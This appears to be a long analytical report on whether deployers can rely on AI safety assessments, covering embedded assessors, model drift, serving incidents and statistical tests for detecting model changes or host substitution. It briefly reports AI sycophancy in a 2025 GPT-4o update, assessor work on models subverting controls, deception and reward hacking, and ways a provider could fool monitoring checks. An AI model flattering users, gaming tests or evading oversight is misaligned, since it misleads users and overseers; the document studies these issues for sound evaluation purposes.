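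Redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on redacted material. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

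OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what it was and wasn't allowed to do. This matters because a clean report is more informative if readers know what the assessors couldn't examine.

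OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work that may be the most useful to an ordinary deployer. Over six weeks, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the test was meant to measure. If Transluce finds that the tests miss a lot, the insurer will have reason to discount similar scores in OpenAI's system cards. If Transluce finds the tests work well, the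 insurer can trust the scores for those behaviours more, but it will still have to measure errors about insurance cover for itself.

#### Assessors and deployers need different things

Apollo explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why assessors want to be inside the company. Testing only the final version before release comes too late for harms that arise during development. It also misses risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as uses of a model that its monitors don't cover.

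That is a good argument about the risks Apollo studies, but the insurer will only ever use the final version. Results from earlier versions matter to a deployer only if they carry over to that one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as launch candidates. Anyone reading their findings needs to know which version each finding came from.

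METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise focuses on what happens inside the developer: its incidents, whether its own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how fast AI is accelerating its research. An assessor with this kind of access could probably also check whether customers get the snapshot described in the system card, but neither Apollo nor Transluce lists this among the subjects of its pilot.

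More auditors may soon be involved. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the company's commitments under the accord. If pilots like Apollo's and Transluce's are enough, a company can meet the pledge without anyone checking which snapshot its customers receive.

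An auditor also needs a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could cleanly verify or disprove, and that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young to supply them. Claims about the chain of custody are much simpler to check. An auditor with access to the servers could test the claim "The API serves the snapshot we evaluated, with these filters" without settling any argument about catastrophic risk.

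### What providers can reasonably keep back

Providers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. An outside review partly supports this. METR saw the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that five of the redactions concerned material that would be damaging to disclose and of little value to the public.

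A provider that discovers a new attack may have to change a filter within hours, and a detailed public notice could show attackers what to try next.

These arguments justify withholding the details of a safeguard, but they are weaker reasons for not identifying the version. A provider could publish a version number and date for each filter without describing how it works. Naming the evaluated snapshot reveals even less, and Anthropic's fixed identifiers show that a large provider can do it. These identifiers help the insurer, which can at least record the exact version its 3,000 tests were meant to cover.

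The host Replicate labels each version of a model with a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files, so any change to them produces a different code. Old versions stay available under their codes. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the host is serving an identical copy. They found no equivalent at any other provider or host. Providers of secret models could publish hashes too, because nobody can learn anything useful about the weights from a hash. The insurer would still have to trust the host to run the files that the hash describes.

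Cryptography may eventually let deployers verify which model produced an answer, rather than having to trust the provider. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves mathematically that this model generated a given answer. It would expose a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the text on its way to the customer. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't check this today.

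The obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that applied to the insurer's model, proving every answer would be impractical, but the insurer could ask for proofs of a random 1% of its 200,000 yearly conversations, chosen after the host had answered. Those 2,000 proofs would take about as much computing as 140,000 to 190,000 ordinary conversations, adding 70 to 95% to the yearly total. If all of them succeeded, the rule of three would limit the share of conversations in which another model had answered to about 0.15%.

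The provider would also have to publish its commitment in the system card. Otherwise, the proofs would show that the model was the same each time, but not that it was the model used in the safety tests.

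## How much do models change after they have been assessed?

Even if a provider's safety tests describe today's service exactly, the service may be different next month. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first widely read attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

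Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would fall from a near-perfect score to near zero without getting any worse at arithmetic. Much of the June code failed only because the model had wrapped it in formatting marks, which the test did not strip out. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime. With these included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June version being worse at following instructions to reason step by step.

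The objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether models are getting worse, but it gives a deployer little reassurance. Suppose the insurer's software expects the single word "covered", and a new version of the model returns the word in bold after a friendly sentence. The software may reject every answer, even though the model interprets the policy as accurately as before.

Random variation does not explain the 2023 results either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked one version the same questions twice, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

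### Six causes

The 2023 study compared two versions that OpenAI had named separately. A deployer's system can also change while the model's name stays the same.

| Cause | Who decides | Does naming a fixed snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a newer snapshot | Provider | Yes |
| Somebody alters the weights behind an existing name | Provider or host | Only if they keep their promise not to |
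| Serving software or number format changes | Provider or host | No |
| System prompts or filters change | Provider, host or deployer | No |
| The provider retires the snapshot | Provider | No |
| The deployer edits its prompt, documents, tools or settings | Deployer | No |

An alias is a name, such as "latest", that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. A deployer that calls an alias has agreed to receive updates, even if its staff do not realise it.

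The cases in the middle rows are harder to police because nobody has settled which changes need a new version name. FINOS's *Lack of foundation model versioning* notes that there is no widely accepted standard, and that updates range from small adjustments of settings to complete retraining. It treats poor versioning as a risk to the client, who cannot test the new model before depending on it.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

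The best count of changes so far comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. For more than four months they sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider or host, and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider or host | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring |
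|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

If changes happen at random at the overall rate of 0.86 a year, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of changing at least once in any twelve months (1 − e^−0.86). At Fireworks' rate, the chance is about 89%.

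Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights stay the same, but each host chooses its own serving software, hardware and number format, and can replace any of them at any time. Despite this, Chauvin and colleagues point out, users might expect open-weight models to be the most stable.

The figure of 37 is uncertain because the study had no independent record of what the companies changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how many of the 37 were false alarms.

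The count may also be too low, since the threshold was set high enough to ignore small shifts. On the other hand, two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so they may be single events counted twice. A real change also may not matter to customers. In one case on Chutes, the decoded text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up text.

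The absence of observed changes at OpenAI is stronger evidence of stability than it would be for a provider with only a few weeks of data. At the overall rate, about six changes would be expected in 6.9 years of monitoring, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. By the rule of three, the record is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 2.3 years. That limit is probably too low, because the 19 endpoints are likely to share software and so are not independent trials.

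The host matters as well as the model. OpenAI's own endpoint for one dated snapshot of GPT-4o showed no change between June and December 2025, while Azure's endpoint labelled "gpt-4o" showed a change. Azure may have pointed the name to a newer snapshot or altered its own software, and token probabilities alone don't show which. The study could follow only services that return these probabilities, which made up 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. The ten companies it monitored did not include Anthropic or Google.

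### What went wrong in 2025

The number of shifts does not show how much harm they do. The most detailed evidence of that harm is in what companies have published after something went wrong.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had around 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it, which took about a day. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured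 flattery.

An assistant with the same fault would be expensive for the insurer, because policyholders usually want to hear that they're covered. A deployer calling a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API was probably unaffected, since the update went to ChatGPT.

Anthropic's trouble that summer came from the serving software and would have reached customers who had named an exact snapshot. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

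- From 5 August, a router sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a change on 29 August made it much worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic finished rolling out the fix on its own platform on 16 September.
- From 25 August to 2 September, a misconfiguration occasionally gave high scores to tokens that made no sense in context, so that an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.
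- Also from 25 August, a fault in the software that selects the most likely tokens sometimes made it drop the best one. The cause lay partly in a mismatch between number formats, and Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5.

The insurer handles 200,000 conversations a year, or about 548 a day. If each conversation were one request, the first fault would have misrouted about 105 of them between 5 and 29 August, and about four in the worst hour. If misrouted requests failed 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, the overall failure rate would have risen to 0.107% at first and to 0.244% in the worst hour. No test of a few thousand answers could detect the first increase, and the second was over before anyone could have measured it. A fault like this adds very little to the yearly loss, but it is worse for the users it affects, because Anthropic's routing tended to send their later requests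 to the same wrong servers.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem. The company says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage, and that the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. It worked out what had happened from users' complaints.

The third kind of incident is a change to a model's instructions. Chauvin and colleagues list three occasions in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. In February the prompt instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May an edit led Grok to raise "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed both changes on employees acting without authority. In July a bad update reintroduced old instructions, and Grok echoed extremist posts by users for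 16 hours. xAI attributed this episode to the code around the chatbot and said the language model itself was not at fault.

An insurer that writes its own system prompt would not have received those instructions, but one employee with access to its prompt can likewise change the assistant for every customer within minutes.

These incidents all drew complaints from many people, which is why the companies explained them. A change that made a model slightly more generous about gradual leaks would probably cause no outcry, so published incidents are a poor guide to how often smaller changes occur.

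### When the name is an alias

The largest reversal on record is in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). One model played a trusting user with conspiratorial or manic ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models. Another model counted the ChatGPT models' bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and good ones, such as pushing back and suggesting help, weighting each by its strength.

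GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good when it was tested with 14 opening prompts in mid-August 2025. When it was tested with the same prompts in October, the proportions were roughly reversed.

A swing this large is unlikely to be explained by the small sample of fourteen conversations, or by the set-ups, which may have differed slightly because the August run came from an existing benchmark. GPT-4o was tested on the same two occasions and scored about the same both times, which suggests that the simulated user and the grader had not changed much.

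Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a model can change dramatically while its version remains the same. Their evidence doesn't quite support that, because they tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI describes as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. A plausible cause of the change is an update described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company reports that on 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and that this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. If the October tests followed that update, the change Kirgis and colleagues measured was a deliberate improvement.

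An assessment can become wrong even when the model improves. If a deployer had tested the model in August and added heavy warnings to compensate for the faults it found, the improved model might have followed those warnings in October by referring every sad customer to a helpline.

OpenAI has continued to update models this way. On 10 February 2026 it changed GPT-5.2 Instant, which developers could reach as gpt-5.2-chat-latest, to give it a more measured tone and put the most important information first. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling the update "Not a huge change". On 28 May OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to produce fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

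Both updates were announced, and most users probably welcomed them. But the insurer's burst-pipe answer may contain one sentence about the excess and another about leaving a house empty for more than 30 days. An update that shortens answers could drop the second sentence and turn a correct answer into a false promise. OpenAI could not have found this error in its own tests, because it doesn't have the insurer's policy.

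### Does a fixed identifier fix behaviour?

The obvious remedy is to call a dated or otherwise fixed snapshot, but the faults of 2025 showed where drift could still happen. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic had said that the company's model files had not changed since launch and added, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (comment preserved by Willison, 2024).

Anthropic's current promise of fixed identifiers is more careful. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, it covers the weights and configuration but not the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, which may change and occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". For models before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic distinguishes dated identifiers, which are fixed, from shorter aliases. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is therefore an alias, although claude-sonnet-4-6, in the same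 format, is a fixed snapshot.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports larger differences. Huang asked models to approve or oppose choices in moral dilemmas, varying the wording and the order of the options to measure how much these affect the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given matched questions in June and again in August 2026, for a total of 768 trials, with the same fixed identifier and client software.

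| What Huang measured | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Pull from asking "approve" or "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Length of written reasoning at the low setting | 279 characters | 0 |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary care | Answered | Refused |

The pulls are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect. One halved while the other stayed the same to three decimal places, so an average of the two would have understated the change in the first. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned in 59% of the June runs and in none of the August runs.

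The halving rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, and Huang accepts that its size is imprecise, although two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%. For comparison, Huang also re-sent identical prompts to other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days, yet its average position on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001. Somebody who compared only Luna's individual answers would have mistaken random variation for drift.

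Those checks cover different models and a different measure, so they don't show whether the halving on Sonnet 4.6 was noise. The other two changes are more convincing. Chance does not explain why a model reasoned in more than half of its runs and then in none, and the new refusals are what one would expect if Anthropic had tightened a safety classifier.

Other explanations are possible. The client software stamped each request with the date and its own version number, and the model could read both, so the June and August inputs were not quite identical. Huang could not identify the mechanism and found no notice from Anthropic about the changes. The results could have occurred without any change to the weights, so Anthropic's promise about them may be true. The cause makes little difference to the insurer. If it sells pet insurance and its assistant starts refusing questions about putting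 an animal down, the assistant has a new fault, whichever component caused it.

Other evidence suggests that fixed identifiers are more stable. OpenAI's dated GPT-4o snapshot stayed stable for six months in the endpoint study, and the physics tests by Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant trend in another snapshot over three months. A snapshot called directly from its developer therefore seems to be the most stable option a deployer can rent. An open-weight model on a third party's servers may change once or twice a year, and an alias can change within two months of a test. These estimates come from a few models at a few companies, and the only direct test of a fixed Claude identifier found a change.

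### When the provider withdraws the snapshot

A fixed identifier also works only until the developer retires the model. According to Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, the company first closes a "deprecated" model to new customers and assigns a retirement date, then stops serving it. It notifies affected customers by email. Releasebot's *Anthropic API Release Notes* records that when Anthropic retired the Claude Sonnet 3.5 models in October 2025, all requests to them returned an error.

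Users can get little notice before a model is removed. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before removing o3 in 2026 but only 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. It began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 23 November, it set a target of 23 December for retiring the model from ordinary chats, according to an entry reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That would be 167 days after the release began.

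These dates apply to ChatGPT, and API models have their own schedules. The ChatGPT dates matter to a deployer whose staff use it at work, because an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol signed in July and valid for twelve months would still be in force more than six months after the model was withdrawn from ChatGPT.

Providers can also retire part of a service. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic announced that requests for the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 would return an error from 30 November, according to its *Release notes*. The model stayed available at normal speed, and Anthropic advised customers who wanted speed to move to Opus 5.5. A deployer that relied on the fast mode would have had to choose between slower answers and a model it had not tested.

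A month is a short time for the insurer. If a claims handler needs three minutes to check each answer, checking 3,000 test answers takes 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time, not including the time needed to fix any problems.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make old models available again. This could allow a disputed answer to be re-examined years later, but it gives customers no right to use the old model in the meantime.

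When a provider retires a model, the assistant stops with an error message, so the change is obvious. Other changes, such as a changed filter, are easier to miss because the assistant keeps working but gives different answers.

### Changes the deployer makes itself

The insurer will probably change its own system more often than the provider does. It revises policy wordings, adds tools, edits the system prompt after complaints and adjusts settings to save money. A sentence added to make the assistant sound more sympathetic could also make it more likely to promise payment.

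Some of these edits don't look like changes to the model. Huang intercepted the text that developers' command-line programs send along with a question. By default, Anthropic's program added descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. Even with everything optional switched off, it added a few hundred characters, and a later release changed how it numbered messages. An employee who installs a routine update to such a program may therefore change every input the model receives.

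Extra text of this kind affected some models much more than others. With reasoning off, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers in a readable format differed by 41 percentage points between a set collected through these programs and a later set collected for the main study. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 0.2 points. The programs may not be responsible for all of the difference, because the two sets were collected on different dates. For Sonnet 4.6, Huang could partly separate the effect of the programs from that of the passage of time, and most of the programs' apparent effect turned out to be due to time.

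Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Kaplan did this to two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using medical advice in which a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful. He then tested their behaviour outside medicine, such as whether they complied with harmful requests or sought resources they didn't need. Harmful advice changed both models' behaviour far more than correct advice did, and the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall safety score would not have shown it.

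The Qwen model can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of its training examples were harmful. When Kaplan switched reasoning off in the same trained models, their answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, so even a few hundred tokens of reasoning had hidden most of the change.

Kaplan caused this damage on purpose, in models far smaller than those the insurer would rent, so the effect may differ in size in the insurer's models. But deployers routinely adjust the setting he switched, because reasoning costs money and makes customers wait. If the insurer tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, it will have tested a configuration that customers no longer use.

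## How can a deployer tell that a model has changed?

The insurer learns of some changes when the provider announces an update or retires a model. To find others, it has to compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones. A difference between two single answers is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model's answers also vary. The insurer needs a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible outputs with the same probabilities.

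The test starts by assuming that nothing has changed. If chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed, the insurer concludes that the model has changed. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and its power is the probability that it detects a real change.

### One letter in, one token out

The cheapest method is logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used to find the 37 suspected changes described earlier. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, or logprobs. A probability of 50%, for example, has a logprob of −0.69. The method has five steps:

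1. Send the prompt "x" and request a single token of output, together with the logprobs of the most likely tokens.
2. Do this several times for the old set and several times for the new one. The benchmark tests used ten of each.
3. Average each token's logprob within each set. If a reply doesn't list a token, use the lowest logprob in that reply.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets, S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i.
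5. Shuffle all 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in January and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 in March. S is then (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.2. If eight of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.8%, and the insurer has good evidence of a change. Step 5, a permutation test, is needed because logprobs fluctuate even when the model stays the same.

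A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most ways of altering a model change nearly all its weights, which shifts its predictions for almost any input. Longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They report the AUC, which is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The costs below are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

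| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares longer texts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two confidence intervals overlap, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is that it costs less. It could also detect smaller changes, such as the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, compared with about one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. All three methods were less reliable at detecting LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less than ordinary training does.

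The main obstacle is access to logprobs, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned up to 20 logprobs per token and Anthropic's returned none.

### Watching near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output text. It relies on inputs for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same score.

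If the scores of two tokens differ by d, the softmax formula gives the higher one a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time, but an update that separates their scores by just 0.05 makes the higher one appear 99.3% of the time. A deployer could see that change from a few outputs. At a temperature of 1, the same update would raise the higher token's share only to 51.2%. If the scores had started a full point apart, a deployer using a temperature of 0.01 would not notice the update, because the leading token would appear practically every time both before and after it.

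The paper's theory makes this precise. For two tokens, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is proportional to

(change in d)² × p(1 − p) ÷ T²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter as the temperature falls, so the signal grows without limit. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the signal disappears.

Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but limited numerical precision and run-to-run noise make them fairly common. The method finds them by sending many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose first output token varies. It then records 50 outputs for each of five such inputs. Each later check takes three more outputs per input and compares them with the record. Even if the model hasn't changed, an input with two evenly matched tokens will give the same token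 three times in a row a quarter of the time, so relying on a single input would cause many false alarms. All five inputs would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

On nine small open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues then looked for near-ties on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 73% of them after trying 1,000 inputs. Trying more inputs, and paying for reasoning tokens where necessary, raised this to 78%.

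Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days also revealed eight lasting changes. In one, the host Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one, as its public changelog confirms. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

The survey of 131 endpoints left out any whose average price was above $0.50 per million tokens. The 53 monitored endpoints came from an earlier selection and were also fairly cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most expensive models an insurer might rent. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. It needs a low temperature too, which some models don't let users set.

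If hosts adopt fully repeatable arithmetic, a model at temperature zero will stop alternating between tokens with almost equal probabilities. Changes would then be easier to detect, because any difference in output for the same prompt would be evidence that something in the system had changed.

### Is the host serving the advertised model?

Comparing a model's answers in March with its answers in January can't reveal a substitution that began before January. An insurer that rents an open-weight model from a host can check for an earlier substitution by running its own copy of the model and comparing the two sets of answers.

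Model equality testing does this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Cai and colleagues describe the statistic, which is

average match within the host's answers + average match within the copy's answers − 2 × average match between the two

One test measures the difference between two sets of model outputs. The difference is zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and a permutation test shows whether a larger value could be due to chance. In experiments on smaller models, the test detected a version stored in eight bits less than 20% of the time. Asking a model what it is worked even worse, because models rarely reported their own size or number format correctly, and a system prompt could make them misidentify themselves.

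The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer from the host per prompt. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) generate 100 answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the model, then order these and the host's answer by how highly the local model ranks their tokens. If the host is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over 100 prompts, the positions of the host's answers should be spread evenly, and clustering at one end indicates a different model.

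The test reliably detected hidden instructions that removed a model's safeguards, but it almost always missed eight-bit versions of two of the three models tested. It did avoid a mistake made by model equality testing, which flagged a Mistral model on one host every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, model equality testing flagged the model only 21% of the time.

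A dishonest host could also send just some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for this. It scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the advertised model:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest hosts differ in temperature and other settings, which shifts all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3 and flags the host if that count is above the normal range for a set of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

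An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. Across 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank-based test and model equality testing, given the same allowance for legitimate differences between hosts, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparisons.

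Even API-TAIL almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the advertised Qwen model, when that release produced long answers on its developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help.

All these comparisons require a trusted copy of the weights. An insurer that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't get one, so it can only compare the model's current outputs with earlier ones.

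### Could a provider hide a change?

A provider that wanted to defeat these tests could recognise a prompt such as "x" and answer it with the old model, or store the old logprobs and return them. It could also stop returning useful data. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had started to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This requirement makes one-token checks more expensive, but Chauvin and colleagues don't show that OpenAI meant to obstruct monitoring.

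They argue that a provider caught faking its answers would suffer more than one caught making an undisclosed update. The insurer can also make its checks harder to recognise by sending ordinary customer questions, with personal details removed, at irregular times. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test to work with such questions for this reason, but haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

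Accidental faults may be harder to detect than deliberate deception. When Anthropic's router sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, an insurer making 24 checks a day would have reached one of those servers about once every five days, if its checks were affected at the same rate. One unusual reading in more than 100 would barely move an average. A change to a filter that applies only to certain kinds of message might not affect the model's response to the letter "x".

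### How many tests show whether a change matters?

An alarm means that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. Logprob tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which might not affect answers about burst pipes. To find out whether customers are worse off, the insurer has to compare failure rates, which takes far more work.

If the old failure rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the number of independent tests needed for each version is approximately

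n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Tests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Kaplan gives a similar figure for research on harmful behaviour, where distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model (the formula gives 4,050).

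A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would cost the insurer another $100,000 a year. To detect it this way, staff would have to mark 47,000 answers, which at three minutes each would take 2,350 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The 3,000 tests that could support the insurer's limit in January can reliably detect only a rise of fivefold or more.

The insurer also has to collect the old version's answers before the change, since it may not be able to query that version afterwards. With fewer than about 7,800 of these answers, the old rate would be too uncertain for the insurer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, however many new answers it marked.

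### Asking the same questions again

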